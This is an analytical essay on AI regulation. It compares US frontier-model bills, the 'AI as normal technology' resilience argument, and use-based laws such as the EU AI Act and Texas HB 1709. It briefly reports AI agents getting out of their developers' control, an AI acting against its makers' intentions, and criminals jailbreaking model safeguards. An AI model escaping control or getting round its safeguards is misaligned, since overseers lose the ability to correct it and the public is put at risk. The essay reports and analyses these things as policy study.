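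The main enforcement power in the July text was an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The text defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model would contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also had to be of a listed kind, such as the model giving somebody help, not otherwise publicly available, in developing a biological weapon. A provisional order needed only a preliminary determination but would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

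Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What the government could block | On what showing | Status, 4 December 2026 |
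|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Release of an advanced model | None at first: the developer needs approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Release, with a separate emergency power to halt a model | For release, that the model seems unacceptably dangerous; for a halt, "a serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Dangerous models; in the July text, also their development and internal use | In the July text, a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Revised bill; the original went to House committees in July |

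None of these is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded the original FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

The MONITOR Act would restrict release the most of the three. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, following an executive order of June 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and must not repeat that failure with AI.

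The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could also require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The emergency power would apply almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes that power as "targeted".

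Other proposals lie outside this range. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). At the other end, a draft that Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

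When officials do nothing, an approval regime keeps a model from being released, whereas a regime of emergency orders allows its release. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year, one of them is dangerous, and approval takes 30 days. An approval regime then delays the 19 harmless models by 570 days in total. Emergency orders delay none of them if officials judge correctly, but somebody has to notice the dangerous model in time. If its developer has already published the weights, the order comes too late.

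### Legal objections to approval

American courts are suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission to speak. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

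A developer that wanted to publish its weights could make the same argument. The government could reply that programmers read source code to learn from it, while hardly anybody reads weights, which exist to make a computer do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Neither case settles whether the government could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

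Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about unchecked power, because emergency declarations and executive orders bypass the processes that make restrictions on liberty democratically accountable. They also expect controls to spread from open-weight models to the research people may share, and they ask supporters of these controls where they would stop.

Supporters can answer that a statute passed by Congress is the normal process, and that it can include limits. Under the July FRONTIER text, each order had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

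Those limits suit an emergency order better than an approval regime, where an official can hold up a model by not deciding. Congress could set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, but an understaffed regulator would then let through models it had not examined. The July summary also gives the developer a right to a hearing but mentions none for users. A hospital that had built its records system on a suspended model would apparently have to rely on the developer to argue its case.

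## AI as normal technology: resilience instead of withholding

The bills before Congress would all give the government some power to keep a dangerous model from the public. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should be very reluctant to use such a power. The two would mostly leave models available and strengthen the defences an attacker must get past, such as hospital software and checks on who can buy synthetic DNA. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and developed it in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson.

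### What "normal" means

*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. It describes today's AI as a tool, predicts that people can keep control of it for the foreseeable future, and recommends that governments treat it like other powerful technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that normal technologies can still have effects nobody predicted, such as the mental health problems that some people developed after long conversations with flattering chatbots.

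The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work in the online journal Jotwell in 2026, thinks the most important effect of the "normal technology" label may be to put the burden of proof on people who expect the coming decades of AI to be unlike anything before. A government that followed Narayanan and Kapoor would want evidence that AI is exceptional before it adopted exceptional rules. The *Wingspread Statement* put the burden on whoever proposes a risky activity, and a strongly precautionary government would likewise want evidence that AI isn't exceptional before it did without such rules.

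### Jobs and slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into products, and changing how people and organisations work, which takes much longer. A developer may train a better model in months, and another company may soon build a legal research tool on it, but law firms could take years to reorganise around the tool. For this reason, they expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

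The main precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors were already treating. Hospitals that have had such an experience are likely to be careful about adopting the next product.

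*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, argues that these examples cover only the most cautious adopters. The project's members also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. It also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters.

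Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Many of the other uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, and both are now old. The point about AI companies is harder to answer, because a company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to persuade another institution, such as a hospital, to adopt it.

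### Misuse and the balance between attack and defence

Slow diffusion does not protect against criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the 2026 essay, because an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. A reader can therefore accept their argument about jobs and reject the one about misuse, as Thompson does. He points out that American unemployment was still under 5% in spring 2026 and that radiologists' employment and pay were rising, but he remains worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

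Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is hard to stop at the model because whether an ability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. Someone planning to defraud a company's employees might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. A marketing department makes the same requests. If the developer blocks them, honest users lose a useful tool, and if it doesn't, the fraud goes ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at later stages of the attack, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. This argument is convincing for fraud, where each request looks innocent, but less so for requests with few innocent uses, such as detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious.

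Defenders can use the models too. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He adds that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a company's closed model, because the company's staff would be watching for them.

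But the normal technology view's reliance on resilience is in tension with its claim that AI will spread slowly. Saxe writes that what matters is who adopts the new abilities, how, and how fast. A criminal gang can start using a model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test the tool, train its staff and schedule the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe these same delays in their argument about jobs. If they are right about slow diffusion, many defenders will start using the new models later than attackers do.

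Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the first self-spreading malware completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at risk again. They even think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage the first time.

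### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Since Thompson had left "extraordinary" regulation undefined, Kapoor and Narayanan supplied a definition. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of these marks:

1. It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, and it is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would deal with the risk.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose customers might misuse its model.
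3. It bypasses normal governance, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They mean this as a scale, where each additional mark requires a stronger justification. Voluntary testing before release is low on the scale, and they call American export controls on chips modest. A president who banned a model by decree because of what somebody might do with it would be near the top. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, has the first two marks but not the third, because it would have gone through Congress.

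The first two marks are also common in ordinary regulation. Drug approval is precautionary, and American pharmacies limit sales of some cold remedies because a few buyers would use them to make methamphetamine. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, burdens innocent suppliers and researchers to prevent attacks that may never happen. But it is easier to justify than a ban on a model, mainly because honest buyers get what they ordered after a short check, so the size of the loss to innocent people seems to matter more than the number of marks.

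### Months of delay and growing controls

Nonproliferation means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a capability. For nuclear weapons, it has required decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, but governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are widely known, and the two estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get.

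Because of this leakage, they expect controls to keep spreading, from one company's model to open-weight models with a similar ability, and perhaps to licences for every release and limits on researchers moving between countries. Officials would have the same reasons to control the next powerful digital technology.

In the history they cite, controls have sometimes grown and sometimes been cut back by courts and legislators. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption. But terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. Joe Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and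 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can still work against those risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

Another objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on those models, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect one flaw to expose all of the products, as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers outside those companies could study the models for safety problems. If somebody stole the weights or found a much cheaper way to train a model, the controls could fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defenses.

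### What they would do instead

Resilience, as they use the word, is society's capacity to deal with harm. It includes reducing the chance that a shock, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model, leads to harm at all, as well as limiting the damage when it does. These are the main measures that Kapoor and Narayanan propose or cite as having worked before:

| Threat | Measure | What it does |
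|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies | Finds flaws before an attacker does |
| Cyberattack | Pay security experts "bug bounties" for flaws in more than technology companies' products | Gives skilled people a reason to report flaws |
| Cyberattack | Improve automated testing, software updates, browsers and operating systems | Protects users who have no security staff |
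| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic biology products | Can stop an attacker at the point of purchase |
| Biological attack | Track access to dangerous materials, and use AI to assess the risk of new compounds | Makes suspicious activity easier to notice |
| Biological attack | Have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help | Shows where the other checks fail |

None of these requires the government to know whether an attacker used a model, or which one. This matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because they think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes. They advise policymakers to prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions about AI proved wrong. Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and hiring more technical experts into government all meet that standard.

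"AI as Normal Technology" proposes encouraging open-weight releases and dividing authority among several regulators. These steps would help if AI stays a normal technology, but the paper admits that they might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That readiness helps less with open-weight models than with most policies, because nobody can recall the copies.

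### Buying time for defenders

The strongest practical reason for withholding a model is that defenders may need more time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that good testing before release could give defenders some of that time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to making the status quo a goal in itself.

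An invented example shows how a delay and resilience work together. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and attackers will have an equally good open-weight model four months later. A hospital using the new model needs nine months to find and fix the flaws in its software, or three if the government pays for extra staff. The table shows how long the hospital remains vulnerable once attackers can find the flaws too.

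| | Everyone gets the model at once | Defenders get it four months early |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra staff | 9 months | 5 months |
| With extra staff | 3 months | None |

A head start of a few months can therefore help a lot if the hospital uses it. The extra staff help more than the head start does, but the hospital needs both to close the gap. A ban that kept the model from everyone would do much worse, because the hospital couldn't use the model to look for flaws and would still have nine months of work to do when the open-weight version arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI's restricted releases in spring 2026, which gave selected organisations time to patch their software, were closer to the right-hand column.

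The head start goes only to those on the list, which may well include a large bank but probably not a village school. Kapoor and Narayanan call the companies' existing programmes for defenders important but insufficient, and want public help to reach institutions without a security team.

### Who pays for resilience

So far governments have paid for little of this. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record underwhelming. They explain that resilience needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and prompt help for thousands of local bodies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at these things. A president can restrict a company far more easily. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

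Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, which it needs for other problems anyway. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide next month about a dangerous model, with hospitals as they are now. If the money for resilience never comes, the choice may be between a flawed restriction and very little protection. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this when they warn that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

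Narayanan's assessment seems to have become gloomier. In 2025 slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risk.

Resilience may also be unfair. The 2026 essay lists as an advantage that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves taxpayers, hospitals and schools to pay for protection against the dangers of those companies' products. A tax on AI companies could correct this, and the 2025 essay suggests one, though to support the arts and journalism. Relatedly, Ohm thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and say too little about the few very rich companies whose power AI is increasing.

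### Harms that allow no recovery

Resilience looks like a poor answer to a pandemic if it means recovering afterwards, because deaths can't be reversed the way a bank can restore its accounts from a backup after a cyberattack. The biological measures in the first table mostly act earlier, by keeping materials from the attacker, so the objection applies to them only where they fail. But a terrorist whom nine suppliers turn away may find a tenth that doesn't check. Where a single failure could kill millions, a government has good reason to want several layers of defence, and a restriction on what the model will explain could be one of them.

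Narayanan and Kapoor would give that layer little weight. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. Whether that argument still holds depends on how much a model helps beyond what people can already find there.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats one catastrophic risk differently, the possibility that an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a huge scale. The paper calls this risk speculative, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares the risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because measurement cannot show whether it will happen.

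The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project's members also recall early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. They conclude that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist. The example is somewhat selective, since other scares have come to nothing, including one they mention themselves, over Halley's Comet in 1910. But waiting for proof in 2020 did great harm, and the precautionary principle's central point is that such waiting can be very harmful.

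The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Their joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), supports four light duties: compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more expertise inside government.

### How the forecasts have fared

The joint statement also contains forecasts with dates. Both teams thought AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and many tests that were hard in 2025 are already largely solved. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team signed this forecast too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous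 open problems in mathematics, and that other proofs were coming "fast and furious". Claude had a human partner, and mathematics needs no laboratory, but the forecast already looks wrong for mathematics, more than two years before its date.

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction has a date. The second would not be refuted by results showing that AI can change people's opinions or talk them into giving to charity, because neither involves acting against their own interests. Such results do make it harder to be confident that human persuaders are near the limit of persuasion.

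The prediction of slow diffusion has held up better so far. A newsletter writer (*How to Think About Technology*) told historians in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", though this is an impression, not a measurement. Programming is an exception, or at least an early case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers that their own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt. Twenty months is too short to confirm or refute a forecast about decades.

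Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their guide that a single breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their framework, since they expect slow effects even from fast progress. The news about mathematics therefore doesn't count against their argument about jobs, but this also makes the argument hard to test. The joint statement is more helpful, because in it they agree that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys AI within the decade that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper.

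The most likely route to that outcome is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near achieving this, and argued that improving a system's design could not remove the obstacles outside the system. They admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of it happening by 2028 at 60%.

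Kapoor and Narayanan now test for it by having leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on their findings. In the first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues report, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Companies have released stronger models since then, and the team plans to repeat the experiment regularly. They have also written at length about cases in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their developers' control, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

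## Regulating uses instead of models

A government can allow a general-purpose model on the market and still forbid particular uses of it. For example, it could bar employers from letting AI reject applicants because of their race, without affecting a pupil who uses the same model as a tutor. Rules on uses therefore seem to avoid the main objection to precaution against a model, since most of the people they restrict are using it in the way the rule targets.

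In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues for regulating how AI is used rather than how it is developed. Perault argues that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but no legislature has written a special code for making hammers. Perault adds that rules on development would favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance, over start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz's funds invest in AI start-ups, so the firm has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. But people with less at stake, including Narayanan and Kapoor, have reached similar conclusions.

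### Harm depends on the use

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with stakes in several AI start-ups, compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?*, a newsletter essay, quotes his view that safety is a property of the application, not the technology. Ng would regulate the products that use the motor, and warns that making the motor's manufacturer liable for all of them would limit what anyone could build with motors.

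Ng draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI safety is not a model property". As the newsletter summarises it, they think that forcing companies to make their models danger-proof doesn't stop determined criminals, who get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, and takes away abilities that honest users need. As with the persuasive email, the model often can't distinguish between these users. Governor Newsom used a version of this reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047.

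The motor comparison overlooks the important fact that misusing a chatbot doesn't require a second manufacturer. Turning a motor into a guided bomb takes a weapons factory, which a government can inspect, but a chatbot user can go from requesting a recipe to asking about explosives by typing another sentence.

There is also a legal reason to focus on uses. A company that builds a credit-scoring system knows how its customer will use it, and often designs it with that customer. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses, and courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee, as Wang and colleagues note. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues would still hold developers partly responsible, because developers keep control of core parts of the system and have great market power. But they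 recommend that regulators generally start from what a system does and the consequences, since a model's size and training computation are poor indicators of either.

Testing a model before release has a similar weakness. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), officials can hardly predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when they certified it. The commentary recommends continuing to evaluate systems in real use, much as governments supervise drivers and doctors.

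Much of the necessary law already exists. Perault notes that statutes on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade have no exception for AI. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, is older than the widespread use of algorithms in medicine, but it still governs how AI tools handle patients' data, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Enforcement is weaker. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need help sharing information, which would require funding.

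Perault also cites the history of the internet, where American law regulated browsers and websites but not the underlying protocols. This precedent is fair but selective, because governments regulate aircraft design and medicine manufacturing in great detail.

Solving some problems with how people use a model still requires the developer's help. The newsletter's author, a professor whose students can get ChatGPT to do their assignments, suggests watermarking its output so that teachers could detect it. OpenAI would have to build in the watermark, and the author doubts that any company would do this unless its competitors did too.

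### Europe's prohibited and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but it mostly classifies uses. It prohibits a few uses. It allows a longer list, called high-risk, on conditions such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and having a person oversee the system. Most other uses carry few duties or none.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date for systems inside regulated products.

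| Category | Examples | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk, stand-alone | Hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, inside a regulated product | Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

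Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also added prohibitions. One, which takes effect on 2 December 2026, bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

Regulating uses separates products that a rule on models would treat alike. A company can sell a writing assistant with few formalities, while another that builds recruitment software on the same model must meet the high-risk conditions. If the second company finds those conditions too expensive, Europe loses one hiring tool, but the model remains available for other uses.

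The boundary is less clear when a customer changes a system's purpose. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Wang and colleagues note that under Article 25 of the Act, a business that changes what a system is for can legally become its provider, the role with the heaviest duties. The recruiter could then have to produce the documentation expected of a software company, for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

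The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so the size of this burden is still largely a guess. In July 2026, two years after the Act became law, the Commission had only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

### A job advertisement in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses can easily be more burdensome than rules on models, though supporters usually present them as the lighter option. Their main example is Texas's HB 1709, which State Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed as the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in December 2024. Legislators seriously considered it until March 2025, and sponsors in at least a dozen states proposed the same basic framework.

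HB 1709 was mainly about discrimination. A business that used AI as a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about a loan, a home or a job, would have had to write a risk management policy and an impact assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be reasonable for a bank that lets software judge loan applications. But they object that the bill also covered general-purpose models, and that "decision" might include every small choice leading to the final one.

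In one hypothetical, a small business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it can't apply. The algorithm has therefore arguably made a decision about access to employment, so the business might owe an impact assessment just for posting the advertisement. The same could be true if the owner had a chatbot draft the job description and the draft differed meaningfully from what the owner would have written. To avoid the requirement in either case, the employer would have to rely on a judge finding that result absurd.

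The bill's text makes the example weaker than it sounds.

| Question | HB 1709 as filed | The job advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bill cover the employer? | Not if it is a small business as the federal Small Business Administration defines one | A small employer owes nothing, but a large one might |
| Is there a consequential decision? | Any decision with a material effect on access to a job | Choosing whom to hire is one; choosing the wording may be |
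| Is AI a "substantial factor"? | It must be likely to alter the outcome and weigh more than any other factor | Hardly, in the hiring itself; quite possibly, in who sees the advertisement |
| Does the exemption for chatbots apply? | Yes, for some that only give information and answer questions, unless they are a substantial factor | This depends on the previous answer |

So the small employer in the example was exempt. For a large company, the result depends on which decision a court looks at. Interviews and CVs will nearly always outweigh the wording of an advertisement in the choice of whom to hire, but the platform's algorithm may well be the biggest factor in who learns about the job. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore stronger for posting the advertisement than for drafting it. The bill protected "consumers", a term it defined to exclude anyone acting in an employment context.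 That might have left out job applicants altogether, although the bill's list of consequential decisions included employment.

A large employer's lawyer might still have recommended completing the assessment. It had eight parts, including the system's purpose, its risk of discrimination, the data it handled, its known limitations and its cybersecurity. The company would have had to repeat it every year and within 90 days of any change that increased the risk of discrimination. If the attorney general found a violation and the company didn't correct it within 30 days, the fine was $50,000 to $100,000.

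Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that users would have had to answer technical questions that experts struggle with. Capriglione's text softened this by requiring only what the user could reasonably know, making developers hand over the necessary documents, and letting one assessment cover several comparable systems. Those provisions would have helped a company with a compliance department more than a manager who wanted to try a chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such laws to move decisions about AI up to senior management, which they think slows the experiments that show people what a new technology is good for. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic benefits of general-purpose technologies often come more from widespread use than from the invention itself.

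Whether rules on uses are less burdensome than rules on models depends largely on how many uses they cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 large employers each spend 20 hours a year assessing any AI involved in their hiring, for a total of 200,000 hours. If ten developers each spent 5,000 hours testing their models instead, the total would be 50,000. But if the law covered only software that ranks or rejects applicants, and 1,000 employers used it, they would spend 20,000 hours in total.

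The two kinds of rule would also address different problems. HB 1709 aimed to stop unfair treatment by banks, landlords and employers, and a developer's tests of whether its model would help with weapons would do little to prevent that. A government worried about both problems might want both kinds of rule, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison of the two burdens doesn't show which it should drop.

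### Uses nobody can list

HB 1709 was broad partly because the uses of a general-purpose model are hard to list in advance. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that nobody could count the full range of applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and that regulating such a model use by use was a losing game of "whac-a-mole", according to testimony on openparliament.ca. A law that lists specific uses will miss the ones people invent later, but a law that covers a broad category, such as every decision that materially affects someone's access to a service, will also cover many harmless uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that laws like HB 1709 could fairly be read to cover millions of benign uses.

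Rules on uses can also lock in current practices. A law might require a person to check every message a clinic sends to patients, because staff do so today. If it later proved better to have an AI system answer at once and pass worrying cases to a nurse, the clinic couldn't make the change. Patients would lose a benefit the legislature had never considered, much as they would if it had banned the model.

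One clause of HB 1709 amounted to a rule on models, because it would have prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that "is capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Read literally, this might have covered nearly every powerful image generator, including those whose developers had tried hard to prevent such images, because a system whose safeguards sometimes fail is still capable of producing them.

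Texas then adopted a much less demanding law. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a later bill with the same title, has been in effect since 1 January 2026 and requires no impact assessments. The attorney general can ask a company to describe its system after receiving a complaint. The clause on abuse material and deepfakes now applies only to systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing them, which no general-purpose developer has. The section on discrimination also requires intent, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself to prove it. An employer whose chatbot accidentally ranked women lower would probably not violate that section, although older civil rights laws would still apply.

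Colorado has retreated too. It passed a broad law on high-risk uses in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement mostly requires businesses to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and to explain an unfavourable result, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). People can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

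The Colorado replacement would probably exempt the employer with the job advertisement, because it excludes language systems that only provide information or produce text that does not determine a decision. The law firm ZwillGen adds that a system must affect the outcome to be covered, whereas the earlier wording included systems capable of affecting it. The change resembles the difference between hazard and risk, and shows that a legislature can write a fairly light rule on uses.

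However, a lighter rule leaves more people unprotected. The privacy group EPIC complains that Colorado exempted many of the industries most likely to automate important decisions, and that residents can't sue companies that violate their rights. Both states replaced a rule that was arguably too broad with one that may be too narrow. HB 1709 is good evidence that rules on uses can be burdensome, but the later laws suggest that they don't have to be.

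### People who ignore the law

A recruiter will usually obey a rule about recruitment. But someone planning a murder is already willing to break a much more serious law, so a ban on using AI for it can deter them only through fear of punishment. Rules on uses are even less effective when a model causes harm during its own development, before it has outside users, as in the experiments described in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026).

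Deterrence depends on both the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $20,000 from a scam and dreads prison as much as losing $500,000. If the chance of conviction is 2%, the expected punishment is equivalent to losing $10,000, so the scam looks worthwhile. At 5%, it is equivalent to losing $25,000, and a calculating fraudster wouldn't try it. The better-trained prosecutors whom Perault wants could raise the odds that much. They could do little about a gang in a country that won't extradite its members, and nothing about a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

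The punishment also comes after the harm. A court can order a fraudster to repay the victims, but it can't undo a pandemic. For this reason, even Wang and colleagues, who strongly favor rules on uses, would let the law single out a technology's properties if rules on effects were demonstrably impractical, the danger was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweighed its harms. One of their examples is requiring image generators to have filters that block intimate pictures of real people, because users can make such pictures instantly and cheaply, and victims have trouble getting them removed. They also think the risk of catastrophe can justify acting on the technology in advance.

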